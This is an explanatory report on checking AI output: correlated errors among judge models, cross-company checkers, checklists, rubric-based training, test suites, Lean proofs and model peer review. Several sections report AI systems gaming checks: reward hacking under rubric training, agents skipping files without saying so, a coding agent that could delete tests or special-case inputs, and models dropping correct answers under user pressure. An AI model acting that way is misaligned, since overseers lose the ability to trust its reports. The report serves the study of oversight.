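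Kohli tried several ways to make the panel more independent. Rewording the question and adding randomness to the answers made no real difference. When the models reasoned step by step, their errors became more alike, and the panel's value fell to 1.94 independent votes. A panel of seven judges, the best from each company, was worth 1.93. The most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

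### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This is the weakest part of the study, but if it is right, people are about twice as independent as the models.

For the human estimate, Kohli drew ten labels for each question at random from the pool of a hundred, so each "person" on the panel is a mixture of many people. This method should give a fair average for people picked at random, but it cannot show how two particular people compare, such as colleagues who picked up the same habits in training together. The human panel also had ten members rather than nine. Putting the implied correlations back into the formula with nine members lowers the human range slightly, to between 3.9 and 5.5.

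How Kohli defined the right answer matters more. The most common human answer counted as correct, so if most people had made the same mistake, a model that avoided it would have been marked wrong. This rule also made it impossible for people to be unanimously wrong, though the models could be. All nine models missed the human answer on 51 questions, and 36 of those were in the third of the questions where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same wrong answer as the panel. Some of the models' shared "errors" were probably defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

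Independent votes aren't necessarily accurate, either. Nine people who answered by tossing coins would make unrelated errors and count as a full nine votes. If some of the human labels were careless, the random mistakes would make people look more independent without making their judgement more useful.

The result for the models holds despite these objections. Kohli also gave the nine judges 1,000 questions from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice doesn't depend on those hundred people's votes. On this test, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Its majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. So the evidence that these models share errors is strong, but the claim that people share only half as many still needs to be tested with real panels and an independent standard of truth.

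### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared errors do not become less common as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using their published answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

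Models from the same company were more alike, and so were models built on the same architecture. But accurate models shared more wrong answers even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with an obvious difficulty, which is that good models agree a lot simply because they are right a lot. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure removes this effect:

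similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity score is 0 for two models that agree only as much as their accuracy implies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the cause is still unknown.

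Faulty answer keys could explain part of both results. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all models that answer correctly are marked as making the same error, and this happens most often to accurate models. But faulty keys probably don't explain the whole pattern, because the overlap is large and appears in several sets of questions.

Shared errors also distort the marks that models give each other. A judge model that makes the same error as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and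 a Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Most of the models in these two studies are well out of date. The newest models may behave differently, but the more accurate models in the studies were less independent, so the findings give no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent. This is a growing concern because, as Goel and colleagues point out, people hand more of the checking to models as mistakes become harder for people to find.

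### Choosing a checker from another company

A common precaution is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models from five families, using true and false claims from five datasets. They compared the models mainly through probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

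When the two models came from different families instead of the same one, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why errors can become less correlated without becoming much rarer. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest is the chance overlap *p*₁*p*₂, which depends entirely on accuracy. A drop of this size in correlation reduces false agreement by about one percentage point, and a slightly less accurate partner can cancel that reduction. Some of the partners from other families were less accurate. When Gorbett and colleagues kept only the three families with more than one model, the difference in accuracy disappeared,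 but the benefit of mixing families was still at most about one point.

False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so a buyer who picks a checker by its maker's name ignores most of what matters. The way to choose is to give both models a sample of real work with known answers and count the errors they share. This test may underestimate shared errors if the sample consists of ready-made claims, as it did in this study, because errors may coincide more when one model checks what another has written.

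### Improving the second opinion

A more accurate checker is the most dependable improvement. Gorbett and colleagues compared the probes with the same models' written answers, after adjusting the written answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. False agreement was 13.3% with written answers and 9.1% with probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, as the chance overlap fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

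In the earlier example, the two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% with a correlation of 0.25, and together they miss 2.1% of false claims. Replacing the weaker checker with another that errs 5% of the time cuts this to 1.4%. Keeping the weaker checker but lowering the correlation to 0.15 helps almost as much, cutting it to 1.5%. Better models tend to share more errors, so the replacement might also raise the correlation, but it would still help unless the correlation reached about 0.40.

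Using the best model alone is sometimes more accurate than taking a vote, as Kurvers and colleagues found with doctors. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) studied seven older models' answers to 555 multiple-choice questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.285, which made the seven equivalent to 2.58 independent votes. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, while the best model was right 95.3% of the time. Yet at least one model was right on 99.8% of the questions, including nearly all those the vote got wrong. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote based on its record on other questions, the vote's accuracy rose to 96.2%.

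That is a small gain over the best model, and setting the weights requires questions with known answers. The gain also depends on the models differing in accuracy. These seven ranged from 63% to 95%. In Kohli's main test, the judges ranged only from 64% to 72%, and weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's score by just 0.2 points.

#### Separate evidence

Two checkers who read the same misleading document can make the same mistake, however different they are and even if one is told to attack the other's answer. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier attempts to deal with this problem in software. In one project, engineers wrote two specifications independently and compared them mathematically, which exposed mistakes in the specifications before anyone wrote the program. In the other, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so they were worded independently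 but relied on the same understanding.

Asking a second model the same question in different words is like the project with one author, while giving it another source, such as the original invoices when the first model read only a summary, is like the project with two. In the studies by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues, every model read the same text, so models with separate sources might do better than those figures suggest. How much better would need to be measured, because two sources can also contain the same error.

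The second model should also work without seeing the first one's answer, for the same reason the FBI adopted blind verification after the Mayfield case. Nee and colleagues tested what happens when a user proposes a wrong answer to a model that has just given the right one. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and Mistral 7B 62.2% of the time. A checker that sees another model's conclusion is in a slightly different situation but faces a similar risk, which the operator can avoid by leaving that conclusion out of the checker's instructions.

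#### Contradictions

A checker can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. In one pair, the first statement is that 61 is less than 72 and the second is that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has certainly made a mistake, and if two models each accept both, they have certainly made the same mistake.

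In the worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, and both accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement, so the contradiction reveals their error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement, and the check cannot distinguish its answers from those of a model that is right. The check therefore shows that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error, while the real figure is 10%.

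On three of the real datasets, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' written answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes. It works worst on models trained to be consistent, where people would most want it. Such a model rarely contradicts itself, so when it is wrong it tends to be wrong about both statements, and passing the check is weak evidence that it is right.

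The models' confidence can help a human reviewer decide which of the remaining agreements to check. Among the claims that two probes had both accepted, Gorbett and colleagues found that 23% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. Checking the least certain claims first more than doubles the number of errors a reviewer finds in the same time, but it misses errors when both models are sure.

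#### People and models together

A person has a different education and different habits from a model, so a person and a model might share fewer errors than two models. Pairing people with software is older than language models. In a British trial of breast screening, described in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one radiologist with detection software found 7.02 cancers per thousand women and two radiologists found 7.06. The software could replace the second reader, but more women were recalled (3.9% against 3.4%).

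Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested the idea with language models on 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors. Five models each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. A program translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, gave it points based on its place on the list and the past accuracy of the doctor or model that proposed it, and ranked the diagnoses by total points.

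Groups that mixed doctors and models did better than doctors alone or models alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding a single doctor still improved their result. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual doctor had named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases.

The doctors' and models' errors were far from independent, since cases that are hard for models are often hard for doctors too. Doctors named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if their misses had been unrelated to the models', they would also have been right in about 51% of the cases the models missed. The published percentages imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between a doctor's misses and a model's.

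When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can differ from each other while correct ones match, but on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are always the same. A hospital would therefore learn more by asking two sources separately what a patient has than by asking the second whether it agrees with the first.

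The doctors in this study answered before any model was involved, and a program combined the answers. A doctor who sees the model's suggestion first may accept it, and the group then loses its independent member. The cases were teaching examples chosen partly because they were interesting, which may exaggerate the benefit. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The best of the five gained least from a doctor's help, so a doctor may add less to a current model, which probably makes fewer mistakes.

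## Do checklists and mechanical checks work on model output?

A second opinion is another judgement, and it can be wrong in the same way as the first. Checklists and mechanical checks rely less on judgement. A checklist breaks a task into steps that somebody either did or did not do. A mechanical check, such as adding up a column of figures or running a program, gives a result that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

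The best-known checklist in medicine is the surgical one that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, the team checks that this is the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the past hour and that the sponge count is complete. Everyone in the room knows how to do these things but can forget them when busy.

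The checklist also requires the team to pause while the surgeon describes what could go wrong. It gives junior staff a reason to speak, because everyone states their name and role, and a nurse who asks about the antibiotics is reading out the next item rather than challenging the surgeon.

### Two studies of surgical checklists

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The hospitals ranged from large ones in London and Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania with three operating rooms. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

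The results from individual hospitals suggest more than one cause. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist had probably corrected a step that staff kept missing. At a hospital in a richer country, teams were already completing all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That share didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The pause and the conversation may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Without a control group, Haynes and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

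Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the province prepared to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either difference could be due to chance.

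Both studies can be right. If the drop in Ontario's death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in those 106,000 operations, so the checklists may still have had a useful benefit. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, which rules out a fall close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw. Ontario also had less to gain, since six in ten of its operations were day surgery. Even in the first study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been chance.

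The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, a visit from the researchers and a report on its weak points. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme. The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010.

*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows how a hospital can report near-perfect compliance when teams are skipping steps. The researchers watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital that had to report its compliance. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. The boxes for the final discussion were always ticked, though the nurses agreed that the team never held it. If a nurse left a box empty, the record came back weeks later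 as her error, and some surgeons were rude to nurses who questioned them. The checklist gave these nurses a form to complete but didn't make it any easier to speak up. The study covered one hospital, several years after Ontario adopted the lists, so it can't prove what happened across the province in 2010.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' records with video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. But in nine operations the team skipped the entire last stage of the list.

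Later studies have not settled how much the checklist helps. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a randomised Norwegian trial of 4,475 operations in which complications fell, and an American study in which infections after bowel surgery halved but deaths did not change. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths associated with Scotland's national programme. A checklist may help only where teams were missing important steps and then start doing them, which would explain the mixed results.

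### Lists of possible answers

Surgical checklists contain actions. Diagnostic checklists contain possible diagnoses, or signs to look for, and the evidence for them is weaker.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 2021) asked 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses and a warning that the correct one might be missing. The list included the correct diagnosis for half of the cases.

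| | Diagnoses that were right | Average confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

The list helped a lot when it contained the answer. When it did not, accuracy was slightly lower than with no list, though that difference could be due to chance. Confidence rose by about ten points whether or not the list contained the answer, after Kämmer and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the case and whether the student was right. When the answer was missing, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 25 points, compared with ten for students who had no list. An incomplete checklist can make people more overconfident, even if they know it may be incomplete.

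A checklist is also little use to someone who can't carry out its steps. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) gave 31 Spanish paediatricians ten heart tracings from children, half of which showed a risk of sudden death. Doctors with a checklist of danger signs detected 72.5% of the abnormalities and those without one detected 79.2%, but the difference was not significant. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that checklists prevent omissions but cannot make up for a lack of expertise.

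*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* reports, however, that clinicians in earlier experiments made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review a diagnosis, both in reading heart tracings and in examining patients with heart valve disease. Reviewing a finished answer may be safer than starting from a list, because the clinician has already thought about the case without the list.

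### What models have in common with surgical teams

Models miss steps too. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a test on 120 legal tasks written by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria for grading the work. When the test launched in July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of all criteria but met every criterion on only 14.2% of tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models did not meet every criterion on any task.

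Small failure rates add up quickly over a long list. If a task had 30 criteria and a model met each with a probability of 93.6%, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be

0.936³⁰ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. Some of the missed criteria are probably mistakes of law and not omissions. But a model that leaves out a few required points in nearly every memo has the kind of problem that a checklist can help with, and going through the list again costs little.

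A reminder probably helps only models that can act on it, since Lee's one-sentence reminder did not detectably help the weakest ones. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest the same limit for doctors.

Reasoning before answering is roughly equivalent to the pause, and it helped GPT-5 up to a point in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The equivalent of a nervous junior is less clear. A model has no career to risk by speaking up, but Nee and colleagues found that some models abandon a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. A checklist item that requires the model to state its objections might help with that, though the surgical studies provide no evidence that it would.

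Like people, models also tick boxes for work they have not done. The agents in the study by NolanSmyth and colleagues, for example, skipped files without telling the user. This is easier to detect in a model than in an operating theatre. Møller and colleagues needed cameras, microphones, everyone's consent and three researchers to find out what the teams had done, whereas software can record every file an agent opens. A program can then compare the checklist with this log and reject any tick that has no matching action. The log proves only that the step took place, because an agent can open a file and still overlook what is in it.

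### Grading work against a list

Rubrics are now a common way to grade long work by models. Harvey describes its own as expert rubrics that set out the format, facts and analysis a correct piece of work must contain. They break a hard question, such as whether a legal memo is good, into many easier ones.

A memo can meet every criterion in a grading rubric and still contain something false. Artificial Analysis and Harvey changed their benchmark's scoring for this reason, after Harvey's studies with lawyers found that fabrications were a major factor in which work they preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes the new version, in which three judge models grade each piece of work against the rubric and a separate check compares it with the documents the model received. If the work contains a material fabrication, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance,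 the task scores zero even if every criterion is met. The results of four of the models, all at their maximum settings, show why this check matters.

| Model | Criteria met | Material fabrications per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

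Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the lawyers' criteria of any model in the top fifteen, but it also averaged more than one serious fabrication per task. A law firm that looked only at the criteria would choose it. GPT-6 Astra met fewer criteria but fabricated far less, and the two models had almost the same score. Which fault is worse depends on the firm. An experienced lawyer may notice a missing section, but a false statement in a complete, well-organised memo is harder to spot.

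The rubric misses fabrications because people write it before the memo exists, when they can list what a good memo must contain but can't predict every false claim a model might add. The fabrication check starts from what the model wrote and looks for support in the documents. Anyone who grades models with a checklist also needs a check like this.

A list of separate items also does little to test how the parts of a response fit together. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells AI tools to lawyers, points out that a response can identify the right legal doctrine and apply it wrongly, or cite a real authority that does not support the point. Yes-or-no criteria can miss both faults, because the first response would pass an item such as "identifies the relevant doctrine" and the second would pass "cites authority".

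### Training models against a list

Developers also use rubrics to train models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers trained a small model this way. They had a larger model write a checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests. The small model produced two answers to a request, and training pushed it towards the one that scored higher on the checklist. It improved on all five benchmarks the researchers used. On one of them, the share of requirements it met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. The other kinds of automatic feedback they tried improved some results and made others worse.

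In early runs, though, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers dealt with this by adding an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and leave out anything unnecessary. They could add that item because they had noticed the problem, but other ways to game a checklist may be harder to notice.

The way developers turn a list into a score makes such tricks likely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical formula for the reward, the number that training tries to increase:

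reward = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge model marks criterion *k* as met and 0 if not, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. If all the weights are positive and no criterion concerns length or relevance, adding material can raise the score but does not lower it. Training therefore favours answers that include as much as possible.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a model that answers health questions scored five points higher for coverage after this training. Its score for appropriateness, on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in the training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters, or several pages, and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

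The same judge model scored both sets of criteria, so the fault lay in the list rather than the judge. When two other judges compared the answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of cases and the other in nearly all. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same split in another medical test, where judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric but the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. Judge models share errors and have their own preferences, so neither result proves which answers doctors would choose, but both are consistent with the physicians' criteria.

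A weak judge adds a second problem, because a model can learn to write answers that get ticks for criteria they don't meet. *Rubric Dropout* measures this as the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects, a gap much like the one between the Copenhagen records and the video. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Both could reduce the problem, but faults that no criterion covers would remain.

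The hospital that Facey and colleagues studied had a similar problem. It had to report completed forms, and nurses completed them for reasons such as avoiding error reports and arguments with surgeons. A model doesn't need a motive to do the same, because training strengthens whatever raised the score. A checklist is therefore a more reliable check on a model that wasn't trained on it, and developers who do train on one should hold back some criteria for testing.

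### Letting a program do the checking

A program can check some criteria in place of a judge. Language models are unreliable at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* uses a program to answer these where possible. Such mechanical checks work on a model's output in the same way that double-entry bookkeeping works on a clerk's.

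Each check covers less than it may appear to. Running a program on test cases shows only that it works on those cases. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed later despite passing every acceptance test. Reconciling totals exposes a miscopied sum, but the books still balance if both sides record a payment that never took place. Looking up a citation shows only that the source exists. Mechanical checks can also raise false alarms. Sánchez's grading program, for example, flagged correct answers because of their format.

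An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. A coding agent told to make a set of failing tests pass could repair the program, but it could also delete the tests or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The test report looks the same in all three cases. Fable 5's repeated training runs in Epoch AI's research trial were a similar way to raise a score without improving the work.

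A person who fakes test results risks losing their job, which probably keeps many people honest. With a model, it is safer to make faking impossible than to rely on a deterrent. The operator can store the tests where the agent cannot change them, a separation that Waites thinks software does better than people. Someone can then run the finished program on tests the agent has never seen. A program that merely recognises the old inputs will fail these. Similarly, the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appeared only on criteria the model had not trained on.

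### What a checked proof certifies

Proof checking is the strictest mechanical check in use. A person or a model writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics, and a program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The program rejects the proof if any step is missing, regardless of how confident the tone is or how famous the author is.

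In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption in computer science, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and a set of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps, which becomes hopeless as *n* grows. Leaving aside minor factors, the hypothesis said:

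there is some δ > 0 for which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(δ*n*) steps

To refute it, one has to prove the opposite:

for every δ > 0, some algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(δ*n*) steps

In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) notes that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean check shows that the theorem in the file follows from the definitions there, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it to be sure of that.

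People do have to read the theorem and the definitions. If the file had "for some δ" in place of "for every δ", Lean would accept a correct proof, but the result would already be known, since algorithms that take about 2^(0.39*n*) steps have existed for years. The definition of a step matters just as much. A machine that could multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step could solve 3-SAT quickly by doing an enormous amount of work in each step. A correct proof about that machine would not refute the hypothesis.

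The refutation states the right thing, but a person who knows the subject has to confirm this, because Lean cannot check whether the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Confirming it takes much less work than checking the proof. Lean also does not check what people write about the theorem. An article that said the result settles whether P equals NP, a more famous question that is still open, would be wrong even though the proof is right. The theorem does not show that the new algorithm is faster than existing ones on any puzzle that somebody needs to solve, either.

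### A report with ten citations

Most of what models write is ordinary prose, which no program can prove correct. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether it should adopt a surgical checklist, and the model writes a report with ten citations. The hospital uses two checks. A program looks up the title and identification number of every source in a library database, and a checklist requires the report to give each study's authors, year, design and number of patients. Five of the ten citations are unsound.

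| Citation | What is wrong with it | Lookup | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The article does not exist | Catches it | Misses it |
| 7 | The identification number belongs to another article | Catches it | Misses it |
| 8 | The report leaves out that the study had no control group | Misses it | Catches it |
| 9 | The report cites the Ontario study as proof that checklists reduced deaths there | Misses it | Misses it |
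| 10 | The report cites the Berlin experiment as proof that lists of diagnoses make doctors more accurate | Misses it | Misses it |

The lookup takes seconds and would have saved some lawyers from citing invented cases in court. The checklist does not catch the invented article, because a model that makes up a study can also make up its design and number of patients. Seven citations pass both checks, but two of them give complete details of real articles that do not support the claim.

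If the hospital added "Does the source support the claim?" to the checklist, a person or a model could tick the box without reading the source. It would be better to make the model copy out the passage it relies on. A program can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, which exposes invented quotations, and a reader only has to compare the passage with the claim. This would probably catch the tenth citation, because a fairly chosen passage about that experiment would mention that the participants were students and that the list helped only when it contained the right diagnosis.

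It might not catch the ninth. The model could copy the sentence in which Urbach and colleagues give the risk of death as 0.71% before the checklist and 0.65% after it. That sentence is real and seems to support the claim, but a few lines later the article concludes that there was no significant reduction. To find that, the reader has to read past the quotation and look for reasons the claim might be wrong.

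## Does adversarial review catch what a confident model gets wrong?

People rarely search for reasons why a convincing claim might be wrong unless it is their job. Adversarial review makes it somebody's job.

From 1587, the Catholic Church's devil's advocate had the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). He might argue, for example, that the miracles credited to a candidate were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, when it streamlined the process. For Mother Teresa's case, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud and argued against her because he believed it, not because it was his job. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

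### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who wrote the article, had tested whether this difference matters. In her first experiment, groups of four people decided how much compensation an injured person should get. They sat behind partitions and exchanged messages by computer, but the experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured a low sum. In some groups, one apparent member argued for a high sum, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She made the same arguments in both cases.

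Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, made assigned and authentic dissent even more alike. Groups discussed a management problem with a dissenter who followed a script. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what the experimenter had asked her to argue. Participants still produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when nobody had asked the dissenter to disagree.

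These experiments measured how broadly the listeners thought, not whether anyone caught a mistake. An assigned critic may be more useful for finding faults in a finished plan. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two kinds of assigned dissent in 25 planning groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but based their plans on better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. The comparison does not show whether either method works better than sincere dissent or no dissent.

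A model told to criticise a document is a devil's advocate in Nemeth's sense, since it would have defended the document if told to. The nearest equivalent of sincere dissent is disagreement between two models that answer the same question separately, before anyone gives them a role. Nemeth's results suggest that people might take such disagreement more seriously than assigned criticism, though her participants thought they were dealing with another person.

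### How many errors do peer reviewers find?

Scientific journals ask other researchers to look for faults in a paper before they publish it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers with nine major errors planted in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed at least two-thirds of the major errors.

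One planted error was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers may have recommended rejection because they found the error, but those who were already suspicious may also have looked harder.

Short training courses made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, and found no improvement in reviewers' reports, although the margin of error was wide. In the one trial that recorded how long reviews took, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper.

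The *BMJ*'s editors know who writes each review, so the reviewers had some reputation to protect, but they still missed most of the errors. Schroter and colleagues did not vary how much reputation was at stake, so reviewers with no reputation to protect might have done even worse.

### Models as peer reviewers

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, ran a similar test on two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The test used 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference after both models' training data ended. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and left evidence in the same paper that contradicted each one. For example, an abstract might report that a method made a program 2.5 times faster when the results still gave 2.25.

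With the ordinary instructions, the models found 12.1% of the errors, and neither noticed any case where Alharbi had reversed the direction of a trend. Adding one sentence that told them to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures raised the share of errors found to 22.2%. An assigned role therefore does help a model find errors, even though Nemeth found that it did little for people's thinking. But the models still missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

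The models' scores were no more useful. Human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. When the models had only the text, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, so they barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones.

In half of the text-only reviews, the models also described figures they had never received, although the instructions on the review form were to write "not assessable" in that case. Supplying the figures made the reviews worse, because the models then gave higher scores and found fewer errors.

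Alharbi also had Qwen2.5-VL act as an editor, reading the paper and its reviews before accepting or rejecting it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6 had the same match rate, and because the model's scores were so high, that rule would accept nearly every paper.

Both models are well behind the best current ones, so a reviewer that a journal would choose today would probably have higher detection rates. But Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested nine other openly available models and found that they also inflated scores, typically rating papers three to five points higher than people did. The models rated their own confidence at 8 to 9 out of 10 however far off they were.

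When people had rated a paper between 7 and 10, the models' scores were within about a point of theirs on average. For papers rated 3 or below, the average difference was between 4.5 and 6.2 points. A reviewer that gives every paper an 8 would also seem accurate on papers that deserve an 8, so the close match on highly rated papers doesn't necessarily show that the models can recognise good ones.

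Human scores are an imperfect standard, since human reviewers miss most planted errors too. Akella and colleagues found that the models' scores tracked papers' later citations better than they tracked the human scores. The models may therefore be somewhat useful for predicting which papers will attract attention, which is different from finding their flaws.

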